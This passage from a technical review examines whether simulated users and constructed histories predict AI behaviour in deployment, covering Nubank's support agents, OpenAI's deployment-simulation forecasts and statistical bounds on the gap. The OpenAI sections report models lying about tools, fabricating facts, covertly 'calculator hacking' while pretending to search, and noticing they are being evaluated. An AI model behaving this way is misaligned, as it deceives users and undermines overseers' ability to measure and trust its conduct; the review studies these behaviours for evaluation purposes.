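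Other studies also suggest that bias may differ between systems. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and human customers on a shop's support tasks. The simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. If one version of an agent improves on hard tasks and another on moderate ones, a test with simulated customers could therefore reverse their order. Changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, moved the agent's success rate by nearly 9 points, so a tester should keep the simulator fixed while comparing versions.

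A simulator can also be biased towards one system. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of realism metrics detected the bias. When they compared six simulators with 351 real sessions, the simulator that behaved most like real users did not produce the agent ranking closest to the reference ranking. A simulator's realism and the accuracy of its rankings are therefore poor evidence of each other.

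### What the live experiments test

Nubank has since replaced Card Delivery with Card Management, which handles a wider range of card requests. The team compared five versions of it in simulated conversations, measuring how often each transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily. The rate was 22.4% for the first version, 16.0% for the fifth, and between 28.8% and 34.0% for the others. If each rate comes from 250 conversations, as in the Card Delivery comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement from the first version to the fifth runs from slightly below zero to about 13 points. Choosing the best of five versions also makes the improvement look larger than it is.

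The bank then tested Card Management against Card Delivery on real customers. Card Management raised the self-service rate, which is the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, by 4.9 points. It also raised the satisfaction score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, by 36.7 points. These gains are large, but they don't show whether the simulator ranked the versions of Card Management correctly, because the live experiment compared Card Management with a different agent. The first version might have beaten Card Delivery by just as much. To check the simulator's choice, Nubank would have to run the first and fifth versions against each other on real customers.

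The second live experiment is closer to a test. The team ran over 16,000 simulated conversations to find an openly available model to replace GPT-5.2 in Card Management, and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Simulated failure rate | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering the right information from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Replacing cards | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
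| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The average of the four rates is 17.2% for GPT-5.2 and 20.9% for Qwen3.5, so choosing by the average would have kept GPT-5.2. The team instead started with Qwen3.5 and revised its prompt, which reduced the failures in looking up status. With real customers, the revised agent raised self-service by 8.8 points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The simulation was clearly useful, since it exposed a serious weakness before any customer encountered it. But the live result also depends on the team's judgment about which failures it could fix, so it doesn't show that simulated scores alone would have been enough to pick the better model.

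The claims about speed need similar care. Nubank took 21.2 days per version for Card Delivery and 4.4 for Card Management, a ratio of 4.8. *Simulation-Maxxing*, a conference talk by Rajpal, who runs Snowglobe, and Gupta (2026), puts the gain at 20 times without defining a baseline. Even the 4.8 ratio compares a first agent with its successor, whose team could reuse much of the earlier work.

Nubank already has most of the data for a stronger test. Gupta and colleagues reported satisfaction scores for Card Delivery's original version and ten later ones, and found that customers were more satisfied with versions that had lower failure rates in offline tests. Those tests could use real conversations, simulated ones or both, so the result is better evidence for the failure scores than for the simulator. Simulating all 11 versions with one fixed configuration would give 55 pairs of versions to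 check against real customers' satisfaction, up from six in the present study. The pairs would not be independent, but a high τ across 11 versions would be very unlikely by chance.

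## Comparing behaviour rates directly: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Nubank's simulated customers differed from real ones in so many ways that the bank could not trace an error in its failure scores to any one difference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an outcome check that differs much less from real use. The method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations between ChatGPT users and one OpenAI model and has the next model write a single new reply in each. The researchers can then measure the error from the histories separately from the error from the software around the model.

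Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers randomly sample user messages from GPT-5.2's conversations and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. A grader (GPT-5 with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour) labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels GPT-5.4's replies to real users, which gives the production rate.

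The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 sample has about 700,000 from two weeks in March. The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release. They revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before seeing the production rates.

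### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Six of the 20 behaviours show how widely the accuracy varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
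| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The forecast rate was 1.7, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a sharp drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

The simplest alternative to a simulation is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation did not do significantly better than that (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The registered test scores each forecast by

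−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies out of N. The score is low if the forecast made the observed count likely. To compare the two methods, subtract the score of last time's rate from the simulation's score, so that a positive difference favours last time's rate. Multiplied by 10,000, the difference is +10.0 for fabricated facts, +5.7 for calculator hacking and −9.7 for lying about tools. The other 17 behaviours add up to only +0.5. The overall result therefore depends mostly on three behaviours, and a good forecast for fabricated facts alone would have tipped the average in favour of the simulation.

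Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and production rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three releases. Some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so even a forecast that only roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses last time's rate.

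The simulation did better at predicting direction. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. The 13 cases come from three releases, and the simulation was right in all four cases from GPT-5.4. Across all tracked behaviours that changed this much, the simulation's accuracy was 84%. For the 14 disallowed-content rates that changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the existing test 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

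For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also more accurate than a forecast of no change from last time for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of its advantage in the first group comes from how the group is defined, since a forecast of no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in it. Nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much.

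The previous model's rate can't predict a behaviour that first appears in the new model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it is one fairly common behaviour that they found in retrospect.

### Separating environment error from history error

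A forecast can be wrong because the histories come from another model's users, or because the test software differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, after its release, write new replies in its own production conversations. Any difference from the production rate must come from the test environment or from chance.

OpenAI measures error by dividing the larger of two rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the true rate is 10. In an invented example, GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 12 of every 100,000 real replies, and the simulated rate per 100,000 is 6 with GPT-5.4's own histories and 9 with GPT-5.2's. The simulations are then wrong by factors of 2 and about 1.3.

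| Error | Rates compared | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment error | 6 simulated with its own histories, 12 in production | 2 times too low |
| History error | 9 with GPT-5.2's histories, 6 with its own | 1.5 times too high |
| Full error | 9 forecast, 12 in production | 1.33 times too low |

The ratios multiply: 6/12 × 9/6 = 9/12. The two errors partly cancel, so fixing only the environment would increase the forecast error from a factor of 1.33 to 1.5. If GPT-5.2's histories had given a rate of 4 instead of 9, both errors would be in the same direction and the full error would be a factor of 3.

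In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause of environment error was that they generated the replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

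No feature check on the history would have revealed this problem. Even with real histories, the forecast for one behaviour was wrong by a factor of 21. Testers who use constructed states should therefore check that the system prompt, tools and settings match the product's before putting much effort into making the history more realistic.

The 2.5, however, comes from replacing real histories with other real ones from the same product a few months earlier, so it is not a limit on the error from constructed histories. It also combines the effects of changes in the users' requests and in the assistant's earlier replies. Conversations with only one user message contain no earlier replies, so comparing their history error with that of longer conversations would help to separate the two effects.

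OpenAI has since changed how it reports forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new and old models on the same histories. Suppose the old model misbehaves at a rate of 10 in production but 5 in simulation, and the new model's simulated rate is 7. The raw forecast is 7, but the simulated rate has risen by a factor of 1.4, and multiplying the old model's production rate by that factor gives a forecast of 14. As with the shared bias in Nubank's comparison, this helps only if the environment distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

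When GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations, the median environment error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It found no calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Given the earlier miss, this is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, unless the changes to the simulation fixed whatever caused the miss.

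### Replacing recent histories with WildChat

Outside testers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply. The forecasts were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production histories. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

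An old public reference set is therefore usable for rough estimates but loses a good deal of accuracy. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from its age, because WildChat also differs from ChatGPT in who used it and why. A cleaner test would run the same new model on ChatGPT histories from different months. Age does seem to matter, because in the production data the typical behaviour's rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation during a deployment may come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts rather than from changes in users. Williams and colleagues conclude that using the most recent histories would probably have been better than sampling from the whole deployment.

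In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat did worst on six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, which leaves little room for such tasks. They put the errors for these six behaviours at about 37 times those for the others. That figure must come from a different calculation than their average error of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, because an error factor can't be below 1. The direction of the difference is therefore safer to rely on than its size.

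WildChat's conversations are more than a year older than GPT-5.1, but they still revealed the model's calculator hacking, at about the same rate as in real use. Old conversations can therefore expose a new misbehaviour if ordinary requests are enough to trigger it.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Results from both methods show a similar trend over time, so much of the agreement may come from newer models doing better on both.

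### Whether simulated conversations look like tests

The researchers checked whether a model would recognise a simulated conversation as a test by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, including some designed to provoke scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

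The formula from the first section converts the gap between 98.9% and 5.38% into a lower bound of 0.93 on the total variation distance between those tests and real use. For the simulated conversations, the lower bound is only 0.003. However, GPT-5.2's task was to recognise evaluations in general, and a classifier trained on real and simulated replies might find differences unrelated to looking like a test. The simulation was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that it didn't write the earlier replies.

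In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 also wrote that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in 0.007% of simulated replies, slightly less often than in real use (0.018%). A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other unexpected events prompt such remarks, and that the simulation may have had fewer such events. If so, the simulated conversations were unrealistically smooth, even though they looked less like tests.

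### Simulated tools in coding sessions

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one reply can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. If an unreleased model acted on live systems, the test itself could delete data or leak secrets. OpenAI therefore has another language model make up the tool results. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, the researchers gave this tool simulator four kinds of help:

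- the original session, including its tool results and any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to online services.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then saw a session's history followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Its error rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate is the same measure as Petri's realism win rate, except that both versions here share a real history, so only the final turn can reveal which one is simulated.

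The 49.5% figure may overstate the simulation's realism. The discriminator and the tool simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so the discriminator may have missed habits it shares with the simulator. GPT-5.4 had also written the real final turns, while GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples could probably learn to tell these two models apart, even if the simulated tool results were perfect. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge simulated GPT-5.6 Sol sessions, the simulated version won 42% of the time.

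These results don't show that the chat forecasts would improve. The experiment measured whether a judge could recognise simulated final turns in coding sessions, and the forecasts for the 20 chat behaviours did not use this tool simulator. The closest thing to an outcome check was a test in which GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the difference between the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour was roughly within sampling error.

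### Limits for long histories

For a tester interested in 200-turn histories, the main limitation is that the new model writes only one reply. If GPT-5.4 tended to agree a little more with the user in every reply, it would gradually become very agreeable over a real conversation. The simulation would show only the last step, because GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they give no figures. Simulating more turns would also require a simulated user, which would introduce other problems.

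OpenAI writes that a useful evaluation should reflect how long real sessions last. It drew this lesson from incidents that led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks.

Long histories may also be too rare in a random sample to measure how often a behaviour occurs in them. As an invented example, suppose one in every 1,000 sampled messages comes after at least 200 turns. A sample of 200,000 would then contain 200 such histories. At calculator hacking's production rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the expected number of cases among them is 0.07. If the behaviour were ten times as common in long histories, the expected number would still be below one. To study rare failures, the researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. The same approach would work for long histories, if enough of them exist.

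The data also leave out traffic in which long and complicated histories are probably common. The chat study excluded business accounts, API use, Codex coding sessions and every conversation with an attached file. It also excluded people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The remaining histories differ slightly from what the model received in production, because OpenAI removes identifying details first. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this step causes false alarms for fabricated facts, and that it may affect two models differently.

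Using the same grader before and after the release doesn't cancel its mistakes. As with contradiction counts in memory stores, false alarms can hide a real difference. If the grader wrongly flagged 20 replies per 100,000 in both sets, true rates of 5 and 10 would be measured as 25 and 30, and a twofold difference would look like a 1.2-fold one. The graders also read the model's private reasoning to detect deception. If future models reason less openly, the graders could miss the same deception before and after the release, and the forecast would appear correct.

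## How much of the variation that matters do the measured features capture?

OpenAI started from real histories, so it could trace most of its largest errors to the software around the model. Constructed histories add another possible source of error, because a set of them can match real use on every measured feature and still differ in something that changes the assistant's behaviour.

Suppose half of all histories are long and half are short, both in real use and in the constructed set. Suppose also that two people share the account in 10% of real histories but only 1% of constructed ones. The tester doesn't measure sharing, which is equally common in long and short histories. The table gives the probability of two behaviours in each kind of history.

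| | Forgetting an instruction | Mixing up two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short history, one user | 0% | 0.1% |
| Short history, shared account | 2% | 2% |
| Long history, one user | 2% | 0.1% |
| Long history, shared account | 4% | 2% |
| Average in real use | 1.2% | 0.29% |
| Average in the constructed set | 1.02% | 0.12% |

The constructed set passes a feature check on length perfectly, but the rates measured on it are 15% too low for forgetting and 59% too low for mixing people up.

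### Why matched features can't rule out a mismatch

Let S be a state and f(S) its features, and let P and Q be the real and constructed distributions, as in the first section. The share of real states with features z, written P_f(z), is the sum of P(x) over all states x that have those features. Q_f(z) is the same sum for Q. Within such a group, some states may be too common in the constructed set and others too rare, and these differences can cancel. Therefore

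|P_f(z) − Q_f(z)| ≤ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the states x with features z.

Adding this up over all z and halving both sides gives

TV(features) ≤ TV(states).

In the example, shared accounts with long histories are 4.5 percentage points too rare in the constructed set, and single-user accounts with long histories are 4.5 points too common. Short histories have the same errors. These errors cancel within each length, so the distance between the length distributions is zero. The distance between the state distributions is half of 4 × 4.5 points, or 0.09.

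If the states are 0.2 apart on one feature, they differ by at least 0.2 overall, apart from sampling error. They may still differ in other ways when the distance on that feature is zero.

### The explained share

Let B(S) be the probability that the tested system shows a behaviour when it starts from state S. Then

explained share = Var(E[B | f]) / Var(B),

where E[B | f] is the average of B among states with the same features. The share is 1 if the features determine the probability completely, and 0 if the average is the same whatever the features are.

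The average probability of forgetting is 2 percentage points higher in long histories, and half the histories are long, so length contributes a variance of 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 squared percentage point. In real use, account sharing adds 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so length explains 1/1.36, or 74%, of the variation in forgetting. In the constructed set, sharing adds only 2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.04, so length explains 96%. Length explains none of the variation in mixing people up in either set.

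The constructed figure is higher because the constructed set contains too few shared accounts. With none, length would explain 100% of the variation in forgetting among constructed states, even though the gap between the real and constructed rates would grow from 0.18 to 0.2 points. A tester should therefore estimate the explained share on real states where possible.

### A limit on the remaining gap

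If the features match exactly, the explained share helps to limit how far apart the two rates can be. Let w(S) = P(S)/Q(S), which is how many times as common a state is in real use as in the constructed set. With all averages taken over constructed states,

real rate − constructed rate = E[(w − 1) B].

When the features match, w averages 1 among the constructed states with any given features, so w − 1 averages zero. E[B | f] is constant among those states, so subtracting it from B changes nothing:

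real rate − constructed rate = E[(w − 1)(B − E[B | f])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of B − E[B | f] is the unexplained part of the variance, so

|gap| ≤ √[(1 − explained share) × Var(B) × χ²].

Here χ², the average of (w − 1)², is the chi-squared distance of real states from constructed states with the same features, averaged over the features. It is zero if the real and constructed sets contain the same states in the same proportions. The share and the variance are also computed over the constructed states.

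In the example, w is 10 for shared accounts and about 0.91 for the others, so χ² is 0.01 × 9² + 0.99 × 0.09², or about 0.82. The unexplained variance is 0.0396 squared points for forgetting and 0.0357 for mixing people up, so the limits are 0.18 and 0.17 points. The actual gaps equal these limits because the only unmeasured difference is a single trait with two values. If there were several unmeasured traits whose effects partly cancelled, the gaps would be smaller than the limits.

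Length explains 96% of the variation in forgetting and none of the variation in mixing people up. But forgetting varies so much more that the unexplained 4% is about as large as all the variation in mixing people up. A high explained share is therefore reassuring only when the total variation is small enough.

Statisticians have similar limits on omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated effect when an analysis leaves out something relevant. *Long Story Short* (2021) compares a "long" analysis that includes the omitted variables with a "short" one that doesn't, and expresses the bias in terms of R², the share of variation that a model explains. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) writes the bias as the average product of an error in the predicted outcome and an error in the weights, which correspond to B − E[B | f] and w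 − 1 above. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) derives a limit from that product in the same way.

These limits depend on unmeasured quantities, so researchers mostly use them to ask how strong an omitted factor would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a tester can accept an error of 0.5 points in the rate of forgetting. With the unexplained variance above, χ² would have to reach 6.3 before the error could be that large. For account sharing, 26% of real accounts would have to be shared, compared with 1% in the constructed set. If the tester finds that implausible, sharing is not a reason to distrust the result, though another unmeasured trait might be.

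### Estimating the share from yes-or-no results

A single run shows whether the behaviour occurred, but not how likely it was. For rare behaviours, most of the variation in these yes-or-no results is chance. In real use, the variance of the forgetting result is about 0.0119, and the variance of the probability of forgetting is 0.000136, about 1% as large. Length explains 74% of the variation in the probability, but a regression of the results on length would have an R² of only 0.8%. So a low R² doesn't show that the tester chose the wrong features.

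The tester can remove the chance part by running the system twice from each state. The covariance of the two results across states equals Var(B). The covariance of the results from two different states with the same features equals Var(E[B | f]). Dividing the second covariance by the first gives the share of Var(B) that the features explain.

This takes a great many runs. The assistant in the example would forget the instruction in both runs for only 2.8 of every 10,000 real states, compared with 1.4 if it were equally likely to forget in every state. Even 20,000 runs would barely distinguish these two rates. The tester also needs real states to start from, which usually requires access to a product's logs.

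### Reweighting the constructed states

A tester who has found a gap between the real and constructed rates may want to know how much of it comes from the measured features. This differs from the explained share. In the example, length explains 96% of the variation in forgetting among constructed states but none of the gap, because the real and constructed states already match in length. Account sharing explains 4% of the variation and the whole gap.

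To estimate the share of a gap, the tester gives each constructed state a weight so that the weighted set has the same features as real use. The weight is P_f(z)/Q_f(z). Suppose a behaviour occurs 12 times per 1,000 in real use and 4 times per 1,000 in a constructed set with too few long histories:

| | Share of real states | Share of constructed states | Weight | Real rate per 1,000 | Constructed rate per 1,000 |
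| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 40% | 20% | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Short | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 12 | 4 |

The reweighted rate is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 per 1,000. Correcting the lengths therefore shrinks the gap by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The other three quarters come from unmeasured differences between the states, from the test software, or from both.

A developer can separate these by running the same system from real histories in the test software, as OpenAI did. If that gave a rate of 10 per 1,000, length would account for 2 of the 8, unmeasured differences between the histories for 4, and the software for 2.

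With many features, few states share exactly the same values. The tester can instead train a classifier to distinguish real from constructed states, using only the features and equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns a constructed state an 80% probability of being real, that state gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The tester can also choose weights that are as equal as possible while making the feature averages of the constructed states match those of the real ones.

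Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, used weights of the second kind on behavioural experiments that other researchers had repeated with different results. They reweighted the second group of participants to resemble the first and measured how much of the difference in results disappeared. Often very little did, although researchers often attribute such differences to the participants, for example to the second group being older. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell, and in others there was strong evidence that the studies had failed to measure something important. Researchers routinely record age and sex, as testers do turns and words, so a similar result for constructed states would not be surprising.

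### Different methods give different shares

The answer of a quarter in the example depends on which set the tester reweights. If the tester instead reweights the real states to match the constructed lengths, the real rate falls to 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 per 1,000. The gap then shrinks from 8 to 4, so length accounts for half of it. This share is larger because long histories add 20 failures per 1,000 in real use but only 10 in the constructed set.

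Social scientists have long dealt with the same ambiguity in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a difference between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for the same characteristics. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this method to research on why a machine-learning model performs worse on new data.

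Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare two groups on a shared distribution, so neither group has to be the standard. In one of their examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The shared distribution gives most weight to kinds of people common in both states. In the length example, 28% of the histories in the shared distribution are long, and length accounts for 40% of the gap.

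*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Applying this method to length and the rates at each length gives 37.5%, halfway between a quarter and a half.

All four figures describe the same data, so anyone reporting a share should name the method. A tester who wants to know what would happen if they corrected the constructed set's features should use the first figure, because it leaves the constructed rates at each length unchanged.

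A share can also be negative or exceed 100%. *Why did the Model Fail?* points out that some shifts improve a model's performance. If reweighting lowered the constructed rate from 4 to 2 per 1,000, the gap would grow from 8 to 10, and the share would be −25%. OpenAI's environment and history errors can similarly cancel each other, so neither is a simple fraction of the total.

### Rare behaviours and missing overlap

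Weights make the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted states can dominate it. A set of n weighted states gives about the same precision as a smaller unweighted set, whose size is n divided by the average squared weight. In the length example that average is 1.25, so 1,000 constructed states give about the same precision as 800 unweighted ones.

The loss would be much larger at Nubank. In real use, 89% of conversations contain at most 50 words from the customer, compared with 22.4% of the 1,000 simulated ones. Reweighting the simulated conversations to match real use would reduce their effective sample size to about 280.

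Rare behaviours add to the difficulty because measuring them takes large samples. With 10,000 states in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the quarter in the length example would run from about 9% to 41%, even if the weights were known exactly. With 1,000, it would run from below zero to over 75%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that if a system fails once in 100,000 runs, estimating its failure rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs.

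Ordinary sampling can miss new kinds of failure for the same reason. Williams and colleagues wanted any new misbehaviour to appear at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They could be confident of this only for misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

Reweighted estimates of rare failures are also usually too low and occasionally much too high. Suppose the tester now measures account sharing and tests 500 constructed histories, about five of which have shared accounts and get a weight of 10 each. About 90% of the time, the assistant won't mix people up in any of those five, and the estimate will miss most of the true failure rate of 0.29%. If the assistant mixes people up in one of them, that failure adds 10/500, or 2 percentage points, and the estimate is about seven times too high.

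*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in tests of generated code. Where the sample covered the failures least, the weighted estimates were far below a direct count, or far above it when one rare failure appeared.

Testers write the states themselves, so they have an easy remedy that social scientists lack. They can construct 500 histories with shared accounts and 500 without, measure the rate in each group, and weight the two rates by the real proportions of 10% and 90%. This requires recording which group each state belongs to. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend recording the mix of scenarios, and keeping simulations that imitate real use separate from those that search for a particular problem.

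Weighting can't help if the constructed set has no examples of a kind that occurs in real use. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler give the example of an experiment that included women and a replication that didn't. Nubank's simulated conversations end after at most eight customer messages, so they can't represent real conversations that run longer. Cai and colleagues compare rates over a shared distribution that excludes such cases, and they count the effect of those cases separately.

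The limit derived above also fails here, because χ² becomes infinite. The simpler limit from the first section, total variation distance times the range of the behaviour's probability, still applies. With no shared accounts in the constructed set, the distance at each length is 0.1 and the range for forgetting is 2 points, so the limit is 0.2 points, which equals the actual gap. But to calculate that range, the tester would have to know how the assistant behaves with shared accounts without having tested any.

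The tester therefore has to trade off overlap against explained share. If length is the only feature, nearly every real history has constructed counterparts, but length may explain little of the behaviour. The complete text explains 100% of the variation by definition, since B depends only on the state. But discriminators can use it to separate most current simulated conversations from real ones, so very few real histories would have counterparts. Cai and colleagues' method allows any set of features, including features learned by a model, so the tester can look for a useful compromise.

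### Related measurements for language models

No one seems to have published an estimate of what share of the gap between a language model's behaviour in constructed states and in real use comes from measured features, or of what share of the variation in behaviour across constructed states those features explain. Several studies measure related quantities.

*DEPART* (2026) measures how much of the variation in test scores between languages disappears after accounting for properties of the languages. This is an explained share, but for languages and average scores instead of states and behaviours. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) uses an Oaxaca-style split on survey answers to measure how far age, education and other characteristics account for differences between income groups, first among people and then among each language model's answers. It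 doesn't split the gap between people and models.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small models on WildChat prompts from one period, group of users or place and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the same source as the test. Larger measured shifts between periods went with more losses. But this correlation across many settings doesn't show how much of the loss in any one setting came from a particular feature.

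The result closest to an adjusted gap comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which studied WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. When OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played the user, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The real users' rate therefore changed by 12 percentage points more than the simulator's, and regression adjustment did not narrow this difference, which was 13 points afterward.

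The simulator responded mainly to something else, which was whether the assistant was right:

| Pushback when the assistant's position was judged | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| gpt-6-luna, after a challenge | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| gpt-6-luna, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% |

A history written with this simulator could have a realistic correction density and still have its corrections in the wrong places. Too many of them would follow the assistant's mistakes, so a tester would learn little about how the assistant handles users who object when it is right. Showing the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users but didn't make it respond more to challenges.

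This finding doesn't apply to every simulator. Users simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their pushback about as much as real users did, but pushed back far too often overall. The measurement is uncertain because language models labelled all the replies. With one alternative judge, there was almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. Huang measured only the users' reactions, so the effect on a tested assistant is unknown.

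### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What was the same or matched | What still differed | Was behaviour checked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated chat users (realsim) | Users' goals; for one simulator, the average number of turns | Words, feedback, disclosure and emotion | No |
| Conversations over weeks (LoCoMo and REALTALK) | Two speakers chatting over many sessions | Variety of emotion, empathy and spacing of sessions | No system was compared on both |
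| Memory and long context | Length of real and synthetic conversations in the sycophancy experiment | Synthetic text had no information about the user | Yes for conversations, with similar effects in two models; not for invented memory stores |
| Coding agents (SWE-chat and SynAE) | In one SynAE test, cities, tool order and closeness to real examples improved | Difficulty of the tasks | Success rates on published benchmarks, but not in real coding sessions |
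| Audits (Petri) | System prompts, tools and code | Harmful tasks and neat storylines | Compared between kinds of audit, but not with real use |
| Bank support agent (Nubank) | The agent and the subject | Number of turns and words | Yes, for four versions |
| Deployment simulation (OpenAI) | Real histories, from the previous model | Software, dates and the model that wrote earlier replies | Yes, for 20 behaviours |

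Only Nubank and OpenAI compared the same system's behaviour in simulation and in real use. Neither published a reweighted rate, although both have the data to calculate one. Nubank could reweight its simulated conversations by length and see whether the failure scores move closer to the real ones. It would have to do this separately for each version, because the direction of the simulator's errors differs between versions.

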